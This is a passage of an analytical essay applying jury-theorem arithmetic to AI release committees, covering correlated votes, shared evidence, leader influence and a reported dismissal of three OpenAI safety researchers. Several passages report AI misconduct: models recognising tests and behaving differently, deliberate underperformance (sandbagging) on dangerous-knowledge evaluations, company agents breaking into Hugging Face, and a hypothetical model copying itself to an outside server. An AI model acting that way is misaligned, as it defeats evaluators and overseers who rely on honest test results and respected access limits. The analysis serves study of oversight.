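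Outside directors are further from the daily pressure to launch, and some are specialists, as Kolter and Christiano are on OpenAI's committee. But they depend on briefings. Suppose briefings disclose the danger in 70% of unsafe systems, and a director votes to hold 90% of the time when the danger is disclosed and 10% of the time when it isn't. The director's chance of voting correctly on an unsafe system is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.66. A director who followed every briefing perfectly would reach 0.70. If briefings disclosed 90% of dangers instead, the original director would reach 0.82. On these assumed figures, improving the briefings this much would help a company more than finding directors who follow them perfectly.

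### When weaker voters help

Suppose a safety researcher is right 90% of the time and two colleagues are each right 60% of the time, all independently. The majority of the three is right if the researcher is right and at least one colleague agrees, or if the researcher is wrong and both colleagues are right:

0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.792

The researcher alone would be right 90% of the time. The colleagues outvote the researcher's mistaken judgment in 3.6% of all cases, but they outvote a correct one in 14.4%.

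Adding two colleagues to an expert and taking a majority vote improves on the expert alone only if the product of the colleagues' odds exceeds the expert's odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. An expert who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9. If the two colleagues are as good as each other, each needs odds above 3, which means being right more than 75% of the time. If each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 92.8% of the time.

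Adding colleagues can make up for their lower accuracy, but it takes many of them. With four colleagues who are each right with probability 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.786, slightly less than with two. It takes 32 colleagues for the majority to be right more often than the expert alone. With 100, the probability reaches about 0.98, provided they are all independent.

Colleagues might also help by knowing things the expert doesn't, which is a good reason to consult them but a weaker reason to give them equal votes. Even if two colleagues, each right with probability 0.6, were always right when the expert was wrong and erred independently the rest of the time, the majority would be right with probability only 0.822. This is because both colleagues would still too often be wrong when the expert was right. If they explained their reasons before the vote, the expert could use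 what they knew without the risk of being outvoted by their mistakes. Giving the expert's vote more weight would also reduce the loss of accuracy.

The same arithmetic applies to the choice between a small panel and a vote of all staff. If five experts are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94.2% of the time, and if they are each right only 75% of the time, their majority is still right 89.6% of the time. With 1,001 independent employees, the majority is right 73.7% of the time if they are right 51% of the time on average, but only 26.3% of the time if that average is 49%. A company would need to know its employees' competence very precisely to tell whether asking all of them would help or hurt.

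The gap is wider on unsafe systems. If employees recognise 90% of safe systems but 45% of unsafe ones, a majority vote among 1,001 employees would release almost every unsafe system. A panel of five who each recognise 70% of unsafe systems would stop 84% of those systems by majority vote.

A forecasting competition shows that weaker members can dilute a group's accuracy. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of AI forecasting programs with a team of ten professional forecasters, on a scale where zero means equally good and a negative score means the programs did worse. The ten best programs together scored −0.26, and all 274 together scored −12.08. The competition tested software rather than employees, and a team picked with knowledge of the results would look better than one picked in advance.

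### Who can say who the experts are?

All of this assumes that the company knows who its experts are. Estlund argued in 2008 that nobody can identify competence beyond reasonable doubt, so people shut out of a decision could rightly object to being ruled by those who claim to know better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point, that even if the members added to a group are weaker, whoever designs the group may not know it. It cites Jan-Willem Romeijn and David Atkinson's 2011 analysis of voting among people of unknown competence.

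In the earlier example, if the company cannot tell which of the three people is right 90% of the time and picks one at random, it has a 70% chance of deciding correctly, compared with 79.2% for a majority vote. Letting one person decide beats the vote only if the company has more than a 64% chance of picking the person who is right 90% of the time.

Past performance is a poor guide to choosing a panel when the questions change. Superforecasters did worst among the groups in Todd's scoring of AI progress but best in the laboratory study, so a company that relied on either result could have chosen badly for the other question.

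Estlund's fairness objection has less force here, because a vote of all staff also excludes nearly everyone a release might harm. A company that prefers such a vote to a panel needs some other reason, such as doubt about whether its managers can pick the panel well.

A company would need decades of real release decisions to learn which members are competent. If it made ten major decisions a year and 5% of the systems were unsafe, it would meet one unsafe system every two years. It would take 40 years to collect twenty cases, which are hardly enough to distinguish a member who recognises 60% of unsafe systems from one who recognises 40%. The company could learn faster by testing candidates on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, although someone who spots planted faults may still miss faults that nobody thought to plant.

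## How much do extra votes add when everyone has seen the same evidence?

Extra votes help a group interpret its evidence correctly, but they don't help when the evidence itself is misleading. If a committee's only report on each model misleads competent readers in 15% of cases, a committee of thousands will still be wrong about 15% of the time. Most of the benefit comes from the first few members. After that, a separate test usually improves decisions more than another member does.

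### Why a secret ballot does not make votes independent

Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a group of economists, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming, and will adopt the majority view. The government stops them from communicating, so none can copy another, but they all read the same published figures. If those figures make the banks look much healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will miss the coming crash, and asking more economists won't help.

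The figures are a common cause of the votes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other common causes include shared methods and even a noisy or overheated room. A secret ballot doesn't remove any of these causes.

Suppose a safety committee reads one evaluation report on each model. In 85% of cases the report points the right way, and each member is right with probability 0.8. In the other 15% the report is misleading, and each member is right with probability 0.3. Over all cases, one member is right 72.5% of the time:

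0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.725

If an observer learns that one member was wrong about a particular model, the observer should raise the probability that the report was misleading from 15% to 38% and lower the probability that a second member was right to 61%. If the first member was right, the probability that the second was also right is 77%. If the votes were independent, it would be 72.5% in either case.

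The dependence between votes disappears once the observer knows which kind of report the committee had. Each member is right with probability 0.8 given a good report and 0.3 given a misleading one, however the others voted. This is called conditional independence. Votes that don't influence one another are independent once we hold their common causes fixed.

### The tension between independence and competence

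*The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* (Dietrich, 2008) explains why we can't save Condorcet's theorem by holding every common cause of the votes fixed and then applying it as before. As we hold more causes fixed, it becomes more plausible that the votes are conditionally independent, but less plausible that voters are competent in every case.

If a company's staff are right about most of its release decisions, their errors across all those decisions will still cluster in the cases where the report was bad, so independence fails. Among decisions made with the same report, briefing and discussion, only private factors still vary between members, such as who slept badly or skipped an appendix, so independence is plausible. But if that report is misleading, members are more likely to be wrong than right, and Condorcet's other premise fails.

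The committee also cannot check which situation it is in. To know whether the report misleads, members would have to know whether the model is safe, which is what they are trying to find out. Dietrich thinks that establishing competence in a specific case may be even harder than answering the original question. An observer who sees that the evidence strongly favours release can predict that most members will vote for it, but can conclude only that each member is either very likely to be right or very likely to be wrong.

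If committee members had the same evidence, started from the same assumptions and reasoned perfectly, they would all vote the same way, and any vote after the first would add nothing. Extra votes are useful only to the extent that members misread or overlook things independently of one another.

### The ceiling set by shared evidence

Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a jury theorem that allows for misleading cases. It keeps conditional independence and assumes that members are equally competent in any given case. Their competence can vary between cases, but it must exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. For example, it must be 0.7 at least as often as it is 0.3.

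Larger groups are then more reliable, but only up to a limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the limit is the chance that the facts all voters share, such as their evidence, favour the truth, plus half the chance that those facts favour neither side. For the safety committee, the limit is 85%.

| Members | Right when the report is good | Right when the report misleads | Right overall |
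|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 72.5% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 82.5% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 5.0% | 85.4% |
| 101 | above 99.9% | below 0.1% | 85.0% |

Going from one member to five adds ten percentage points, and adding any number after that adds less than three. The middle column is worrying because it shows that bigger committees do worse when the report misleads. In that case, a single member still has a 30% chance of getting the answer right, while a majority vote of 101 members has almost no chance.

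Fifteen members do slightly better than 101 because the example breaks the theorem's premise, since members have a competence of 0.3 in some cases but never 0.7. With fifteen members, the majority is already right on nearly all good reports, so adding more members mainly reduces the chance that it is right by luck on a misleading one. If competence on good reports were 0.7 instead of 0.8, the premise would hold and reliability would rise steadily towards the same 85%, from 64% for one member to 74% for five and 78% for nine.

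Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, had already found such a ceiling for court cases. In one example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, and the hair convinces every juror that the person is guilty. Many earlier models allowed for dependence between jurors, such as jurors following a leader, but in those models moderate correlation only slows the majority's approach to certainty. In Dietrich and List's model, the limit on the majority's accuracy is itself lower, because jurors learn about the crime only through the evidence. Jurors are competent in this model if they read the evidence as an ideal observer would, someone who interprets it perfectly but doesn't know the truth. Evidence is misleading if even that observer would reach the wrong verdict.

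In their model, a unanimous vote is also weaker evidence than it would be from independent members. Suppose the ideal reading is right 85% of the time for safe and unsafe systems alike, each member matches it with probability 0.7, and both options were equally likely to be the better one beforehand. A 5–0 vote is then right with probability 0.84, compared with 0.986 for five independent members who are each right 70% of the time. Adding more members who all agree can raise the 0.84 only to 0.85, so a court that required 95% certainty could never convict on evidence of this quality, however many jurors agreed. In a very large group, a 70–30 split is as strong as unanimity, because either result shows what the ideal reading is, and that reading is right only 85% of the time.

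Dietrich and List allow the evidence to be better in one direction than in the other, which matters a good deal for AI releases. Suppose reports are right about 98% of safe systems but only 60% of unsafe ones, and 5% of systems are unsafe. The reports are right 96% of the time overall, but a committee relying on them, however large, would stop at most 60% of the unsafe systems by majority vote. If a very large committee voted unanimously for release, the chance that the system was unsafe would fall only from 5% to 2.1%.

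### How many votes is a correlated group worth?

The loss from shared errors can also be expressed as a number of votes. If every pair of members has the same correlation ρ, from 0 for none to 1 for members who are always right and wrong together, then n members count as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. The formula comes from survey statistics, where it gives the number of independent answers whose average would be as precise as that of a correlated sample. With 100 voters and a correlation of 0.25, it gives 100/25.75, or about four. Another 900 voters would add only about a tenth of a vote, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ.

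Even a fairly weak correlation between votes can sharply limit how much extra votes add. In the safety committee's case, the correlation ρ is about 0.16, so even a huge committee counts as roughly six independent votes. Putting that number into Condorcet's formula would still overstate the committee's accuracy. Five independent members who were each right 72.5% of the time would produce a correct majority 86.8% of the time, which the real committee can't match at any size.

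The formula goes wrong because the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often a majority is right. Consider three members who are each right 60% of the time, with a correlation of 0.25 between every pair. The formula counts them as two votes, but their errors could follow either of these patterns:

| Pattern | None right | One right | Two right | Three right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
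| Members mostly err alone | 22% | 0% | 54% | 24% | 78% |
| Members mostly err in pairs | 4% | 54% | 0% | 42% | 42% |

Three independent members would reach 64.8%. So with the same competence and the same pairwise correlation, a majority can be much better than independent voters or worse than a single member. A real committee would probably fall between these two extremes. Krishna Ladha modelled dependence through pairwise correlations in 1992, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites later work by Kaniovski and by Pivato on forms of dependence that such correlations can't describe. To predict a majority's accuracy, a company would need to know how often three or more committee members err together, and that takes a longer record of decisions than any company is likely to have.

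### When a model recognises the test

An AI model that behaves well because it knows researchers are testing it can mislead everyone who reads the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that this "evaluation awareness" may be more common than the company believes. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its models sometimes recognised tests and changed their behaviour. GPT-6 Astra underperformed on a test of dangerous knowledge because testers told it to, but a model might also do this on its own to improve its chances of deployment.

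A low score on such a test could therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or is hiding it. Ten more committee members looking at the same score would be no better able to tell which. The 15% in the safety committee's example is an assumption, and nobody knows the real figure. Anthropic concedes that its methods for measuring evaluation awareness are imperfect, so models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

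An outside review of Anthropic's Risk Report illustrates both the weakness and the value of an extra reader. Three researchers at the evaluator METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their review was relatively light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, they questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

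Anthropic and METR both judged that the risk was low, but METR worked from Anthropic's own account, so counting its judgment as a second vote adds little. METR also criticized the methodology, which a yes-or-no vote doesn't record. Dietrich and List's jurors can't say that the evidence is too thin to settle the case, but a release committee can if its rules let it ask for more tests. A committee that allows only "release" or "hold" votes loses criticism of the evidence, which is the most useful thing an extra reader can offer.

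### Voters who ask the same AI

Directors and staff who use AI models to work through long reports can make the same errors even if they never discuss a case. If they all ask the same model and it fails to flag a danger, they may all overlook it.

In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured how much separate information teams of AI models provide. In their main experiments, up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered difficult exam questions, graduate science questions and arithmetic problems. The copies first answered alone, then revised their answers twice after seeing the others' answers. Judged by the variety of the final answers, 30 copies provided about as much separate information as 1.2 independent advisers on the exam and science questions and 1.8 on the arithmetic.

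Discussion was only part of the cause. On the exam questions, agreement between copies was already about 0.97, where 1 is complete agreement, before any copy had seen another's answer. On the arithmetic, it started at 0.51 and rose to 0.78 after the copies revised their answers. When copies revised their arithmetic without seeing relevant answers from the others, 30 of them counted as about six advisers. Of the changes Bertalanič and Fortuna tested, only mixing models from different families removed the limit on the exam questions; changing how the copies communicated did not.

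These numbers probably overstate shared error, since copies that agree on a correct answer also count as redundant. But when Bertalanič and Fortuna looked at whether copies were right and wrong on the same questions, the benefit of adding copies levelled off on the arithmetic problems too, with or without discussion. The models were much weaker than today's best, and exam questions are very different from release decisions, so the figures do not apply directly to a boardroom vote.

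Sasahara and colleagues cite measurements in which pairs of leading models with similar accuracy gave different answers to 16–38% of multiple-choice questions. These rates alone don't show that the models' errors are independent, because the rate we would expect from independent errors depends on how accurate the models are and how many answers they could choose from. For example, two independent advisers who were each right 80% of the time would disagree on 32% of yes-or-no questions.

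Sasahara and colleagues find in simulations that shared errors make unanimity less reassuring. All five members of the safety committee would be wrong in 2.5% of cases, about 16 times as often as five independent members with the same average competence. The committee's unanimous decisions would be wrong 8.4% of the time, compared with 0.8% for the independent members. Sasahara and colleagues also cite experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as if they were independent.

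Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review its misalignment assessment, and included the review in its report. Claude may well catch mistakes that people miss. But if it shares blind spots with the models being assessed, or with the staff who use it in their work, its approval adds less than an independent reviewer's would.

### Separate tests and outside evaluators

A committee can get past the ceiling by obtaining more evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each run their own test for a virus, so each extra doctor adds information as well as an opinion. Suppose each member of the safety committee had a separate report, and each report pointed to the better option in 85% of cases, independently of the others.

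| Members | All read one report | Each reads a separate report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| 5 | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| 15 | 85.4% | 97.0% |
| 101 | 85.0% | above 99.9% |

The right-hand column is too optimistic for real tests. The Encyclopedia points out that something unusual about the patient's body could spoil every doctor's test at once, and a model that recognises tests could do the same to every evaluator's. Suppose a model fools all evaluators in 5% of cases, their other errors are independent, and each evaluator is still wrong 15% of the time overall. The majority of three evaluations would then be right 92% of the time, compared with 85% for a single one, but adding more evaluations could never raise accuracy above 95%. To exceed that limit, the company would need evidence that doesn't depend on the model failing to recognise a test, such as records of what it did in ordinary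 use.

Members with separate results should normally share them before voting. Suppose two members ran routine tests and found nothing, while a third caught the model copying itself to an outside server. If each votes on their own result alone, release wins two to one. If they share results first, the other two will probably change their minds. Sharing gives everyone the same evidence, which makes their votes less independent, but the Encyclopedia argues that it usually makes up for this by raising members' competence. Sharing can also spread a misleading result to members who would otherwise have judged correctly.

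Outside evaluators add the most when they can collect their own evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) assessed the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. This time METR had a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the access covered about 11 weeks and included interviews with employees. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but it thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The October and November reviews dealt with different risks, so comparing them can't show how much the extra access changed METR's conclusions.

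Even then, the company under review controls much of what an evaluator sees and publishes. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. In November, redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates of how fast Anthropic's progress was accelerating. Scripps News reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free usage.

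An evaluator that everyone relies on can become a common cause of error. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If METR's methods missed some kind of misbehaviour, they could miss it at all four companies, and the same mistake might then reassure all four boards. A company that already works with METR would probably learn more from an evaluator with different methods than from a second METR review.

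## What do shared ideology, shared interests and influential leaders do to a vote?

Shared ideology, shared interests and influential leaders make a majority weaker evidence than the same number of independent votes would be. People who share an ideology reason from the same assumptions, so they tend to misjudge the same models. People who share an interest lean the same way whatever the evidence. When a leader has power over careers, members who disagree may keep quiet, so their dissent isn't counted. Giving each member a separate test report helps against misleading evidence but does little about these three problems.

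A shared interest can make a majority worse at stopping unsafe systems. Suppose five committee members with nothing at stake would each recognise 75% of safe systems and 75% of unsafe ones. Their majority would be right about 90% of both. Now suppose all five own shares that would gain from a launch, and this changes one in three of their votes to hold into votes to release. Each member then recognises 83% of safe systems but only 50% of unsafe ones. The majority releases 96% of the safe systems but stops only half of the unsafe ones, and adding more members with the same shares would not help it stop more.

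### When voters copy a leader

Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, were among the first to build a jury theorem around an opinion leader, a person or source whose judgment voters may copy. In their model, each voter copies the leader with probability π and otherwise judges alone, with competence p. Voters decide independently of one another whether to copy, so the leader is the only link between their votes.

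If the leader is right, each voter is right with probability p + π(1 − p). If the leader is wrong, only voters who judge for themselves can be right, so the probability falls to p(1 − π). A large group will still outvote the leader's mistake if that figure is above one half. It will follow the leader into error once

π > 1 − 1/(2p)

At a competence of 0.6, the threshold is one in six. A large enough staff would therefore repeat almost every mistake the chief executive made if each employee went along with the chief executive on one decision in five and judged honestly on the other four, even though such employees would hardly seem servile. At a competence of 0.8, the threshold is three in eight, so better judges can copy more often before this happens.

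The table gives the chance that a majority is right if the leader and the voters all have a competence of 0.6.

| Chance of copying the leader | 5 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 98% | above 99% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 91% | above 99% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 74% | 64% |
| 0.3 | 66% | 62% | 60% |

A committee of five loses little accuracy when its members copy a leader, because pooling five votes of this quality adds little to begin with. A vote of all staff can lose nearly all the accuracy that pooling adds. Above the threshold, very large groups also do worse than smaller ones, because their majorities repeat the leader's errors more reliably. When voters copy one time in five, going from 101 voters to 1,001 lowers the majority's accuracy from 74% to 64%.

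The copying that does this damage would be almost invisible in a voting record. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, proves that if the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is

ρ = π²

At the threshold of one in six, the correlation is 1/36, or less than 0.03. By the formula for the effective number of votes, even a huge group with this correlation is equivalent to about 36 independent voters, who would be right 89% of the time. But just past the threshold, the real group's accuracy approaches the leader's own 60% as the group grows. An observer comparing just two voters would need a record of about 5,000 decisions to tell a correlation this weak from chance.

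Karge credits the exact threshold to Spiekermann and Goodin (2012), in *Courts of many minds*, who also allowed the leader to be better or worse than the voters. A better leader changes the picture for small committees. If the leader is right 90% of the time and five voters with a competence of 0.6 copy three times in ten, their majority is right 81% of the time instead of 68%. The same habit among 1,001 voters would lower their accuracy from near-certainty to 90%. So deferring to a good leader can help a small committee while wasting most of what a large group could add. (The five would do better still to let the leader decide.)

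A good leader's influence is also harder to detect. Karge's more general formula gives a correlation of about 0.04 in that example, compared with 0.09 for a leader no better than the voters, even though voters copy the leader equally often in both cases.

With more than two options, it can take even less copying to mislead a group. Suppose each member of a large group, deciding on their own, would choose the best of three options with probability 0.4 and the next most popular with probability 0.35. If the leader backs the second option, that option wins once members copy the leader more than about 4.8% of the time. One well-liked executive's preference could therefore decide a staff vote between releasing, restricting and holding a model, unless the staff clearly favoured the best option beforehand.

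The model does not account for differences in how readily real voters copy, or for the possibility that they copy most when a case is hard and their own judgment is weakest. It also does not cover cases with several leaders who disagree.

### Committed partisans in a network

Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, study a vote in which a few partisans on each side never change their minds and everyone else is open to persuasion. The open-minded voters start with no information of their own. One at a time, they copy the current view of someone picked at random, either another voter or a partisan. After a long period of this, they vote.

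Suppose three partisans back the better option and two back the worse one. If voters listened only to the partisans, each would independently be right 60% of the time, and the majority vote of a large group would almost certainly be right. If voters also copy one another, each is still right 60% of the time, but they tend to be wrong together. By Braha and de Aguiar's formulas, a majority vote among five people is then right 64% of the time, compared with 68% if they voted independently, and its accuracy approaches only 69% as the group grows.

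In this model, discussion makes the majority less accurate, although a majority still does better than a single voter picked at random. If voters even occasionally adopt the opposite of the view they hear, and the number of partisans stays fixed, a large enough group does no better than a coin toss, because these contrarian reactions outweigh the partisans' small lead.

A majority's accuracy also depends on who talks to whom. Braha and de Aguiar simulated 501 voters with an average of about eight connections each. Votes were more strongly correlated and majorities were less accurate when a few people had far more connections than the rest. The opposite happened when voters formed a ring and talked only to their neighbours. A company in which everyone reads the same few senior researchers resembles the first network. But the voters in this model pass on opinions without reasons or evidence,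 so the results are a warning about imitation and don't show that a committee should avoid discussing a test report.

### How an organisation comes to share an outlook

A company's staff can grow more alike in their views without anyone persuading anyone else. People apply to companies whose aims they share, managers hire people they expect to get on with, and people who disagree with the company's direction are more likely to leave.

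Departures alone can greatly change the mix of views in a company, even if nobody changes their mind and hiring doesn't favor either side. Suppose 30% of the staff at a company of 1,000 people are cautious about releases. Each year, 20% of the cautious staff and 5% of the others leave, and the company replaces them with recruits, of whom 30% are cautious. After five years, the cautious share has fallen to 18%, and in the long run it settles at about 10%.

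OpenAI lost cautious staff in this way in 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight recent departures of people known for worrying about AI safety. OpenAI had reportedly fired two of them, both researchers, over alleged leaks. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on controlling future AI systems, complained on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". At least four of the eight appear not to have signed the 2023 staff letter demanding Altman's return, so the company seems to have lost several people who had already shown they would not always join a large majority.

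Money can work in the same direction. Many employees of AI companies hold equity, which gains value if a launch succeeds. Equity can also make criticism costly. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the eight, said he gave up his so that he would be free to criticise OpenAI. No published study seems to measure how far equity changes what employees think about a release. Employees who own shares may also have joined because they already believed in the company's products, so even a strong link between owning equity and supporting a release wouldn't show that the equity caused the support.

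The staff of AI companies don't all think alike, however. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development. She guessed that this was 8–10% of staff at the leading companies, which is a rough lower limit on how many employees are worried enough to say so publicly. Another OpenAI researcher, Mikita Balesni, put the chance that AI will kill everyone above 10%.

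### Leaning towards release or towards delay

A shared ideology can lead members to wrongly approve a release or wrongly block one. Members may treat every ambiguous test result as acceptable if they believe that a rival will soon release something worse. If they believe instead that advanced models routinely hide their intentions, they may treat the same result as proof of danger and hold back systems that would have done more good than harm.

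Suppose members who lean towards release recognise 90% of safe systems but only 40% of unsafe ones, and members who lean towards delay do the reverse. Neutral members recognise 65% of each. The table compares three committees of five, assuming members err independently apart from these leanings.

| Committee | Safe systems released | Unsafe systems held |
|---|---|---|
| Five who lean towards release | 99% | 32% |
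| Five who lean towards delay | 32% | 99% |
| Two of each and one neutral member | 79% | 79% |

The mixed committee does slightly better than five neutral members, who would be right 76% of the time. A company can therefore gain from recruiting people with opposite leanings, without having to find neutral people. But the mixed committee would delay about one safe system in five.

A company that wants voters with different beliefs has to find out what people believe before appointing them, because different job titles don't guarantee different beliefs. A lawyer, an engineer and a product manager who all joined because they expected AI to do enormous good may agree on the question that decides the vote.

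### What discussion does to like-minded groups

After discussing an issue, members of a like-minded group tend to hold a more extreme version of the view they started with. Psychologists call this group polarisation. One reason is that most of the arguments they hear support the side they already favour. Another is that people become more confident when others agree with them.

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie put 63 Colorado citizens into ten small groups, each drawn entirely from either Boulder, which is mostly liberal, or Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. The groups discussed a treaty on global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants recorded their opinions anonymously before and after the discussion.

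The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. On a ten-point scale of support for the climate treaty, the average in Colorado Springs fell from about 5 to about 3. In Boulder, the average was already above 9 and rose slightly. Members of the same group also agreed more with one another after the discussion, so a vote then would have looked more decisive than one before it.

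The experiment is a limited guide to safety committees. The participants discussed political questions briefly and without a technical report, and Schkade and colleagues measured opinions rather than accuracy. But a release decision, like a political question, involves both facts and values, and committee members who all lean the same way would hear similarly one-sided arguments.

### When agreement reflects knowledge

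Experts may often agree because they know the subject. Nearly all engineers would reject a design for a perpetual motion machine, and their similar training is no reason to doubt them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared concepts and hypotheses among the common causes that influence several people's votes, and those shared concepts can be good ones. A safety team, for example, may agree about a model because its members learned from the same well-run experiments.

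The Colorado groups show that growing agreement isn't a sign of knowledge, although the objection is right that it need not be a sign of bias. Groups in both cities moved towards consensus, but the two cities' groups moved in opposite directions on the same questions. If any of those questions had a right answer, discussion took one city's groups further from it.

Agreement is better evidence when it comes from people whose ideologies or interests would normally divide them. Balesni and another researcher, Tomek Korbak, led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve people's ability to read a model's written reasoning. Its co-authors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. These companies compete, and a design with less readable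 reasoning might be more capable, so their commercial interests don't obviously explain the agreement, though a shared research culture might.

A committee can also ask its members beforehand which test result would change their vote. If they all favour release but can name a plausible result that would make them hold the model back, they are at least relying on the evidence. If nobody can name one, their unanimity reflects their outlook more than the evidence about the model.

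### The managers' decision before the Challenger launch

A vote can also go wrong because the people who disagree do not take part. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the cold would stop the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints from sealing properly, and recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast was much colder.

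According to the 1986 report of the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, NASA officials challenged the recommendation during a teleconference, and Thiokol asked for a short break to discuss it privately. During the break, which lasted about half an hour, two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, then said they had to make a management decision. He told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Mason and Lund, made the final decision without polling the engineers, and Thiokol told NASA that it now supported the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

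The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at NASA's urging, against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer. Lund, the one manager whose job was to speak for the engineers, changed his position after his superior urged him to think like a manager. Anyone who knew only that four managers had agreed would have thought the launch had solid support.

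The managers had also reversed the burden of proof. Thiokol normally had to show that a launch was safe, but Lund told the commission that the managers had ended up trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and could not. If members vote to hold a release only when someone can prove danger, thin evidence makes release more likely, even though it is a reason to wait.

The Challenger launch decision is famous because it was wrong. It shows how a company can set aside its experts' objections within half an hour, but a single disaster can't show how often this happens, or how often managers overrule engineers and turn out to be right.

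### How rarely directors vote against management

Minutes of ordinary board meetings give a better idea of how common dissent is. For *What do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) obtained a year of complete board minutes from each of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. Nine also supplied the minutes of their board committees. The researchers coded 1,422 decisions and 1,037 updates from 402 meetings.

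The boards partly or wholly disagreed with the chief executive in 2.5% of votes. (The paper's abstract gives 3.3%, but its main text uses that figure for votes that were not unanimous.) Boards considered more than one option on only about 1% of issues. The chief executive attended almost every meeting.

Low dissent doesn't prove that directors were timid. Chief executives may have withdrawn proposals they expected to lose, or changed them in private conversations that the minutes don't record. The boards also asked for more information on 8% of issues and took some initiative of their own on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or voted against the chief executive.

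Still, a board that almost always approves can't be stopping many bad proposals by its votes. Suppose 5% of the systems a safety committee reviews are unsafe, and the committee rejects 2.5% of all proposed releases. Even if every rejection were correct, the committee would stop only half of the unsafe systems. An outsider who knew the committee's rejection rate could calculate this limit without knowing anything about its members.

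The study also suggests that removing financial interests would not be enough to produce dissent. Directors of these companies received a fixed fee of $185–350 per meeting and had no direct financial reason to maximise the firm's value, but they voted with the chief executive almost every time. However, ministers appointed them, so they may have had other reasons to avoid conflict. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach also argue, but cannot show, that boards elsewhere behave similarly.

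### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and Wang, who all worked on safety. They had recently argued for slower development, models whose reasoning people can read, and closer work with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of how the company's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

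OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that there had been a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also told reporters that the three had broken its policies more than once.

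The researchers deny sharing confidential information and call the stated reasons a pretext. They say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled and gave them different reasons. Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, and Balesni says it accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, though it had given her that access for recruiting and she had asked it to remove it. Hindustan Times reports that investigators looking into a leak about the design of OpenAI's models asked the researchers to unlock their phones. The investigators found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to an outside researcher. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

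The public evidence doesn't settle which account is true. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the further breach it alleges, and the researchers have an obvious interest in being believed. But whichever account is true, what the remaining staff believe is what matters for a later vote on a release. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* points out that a company that had retaliated against critics would have strong reasons to deny it, so employees learn little from its denial.

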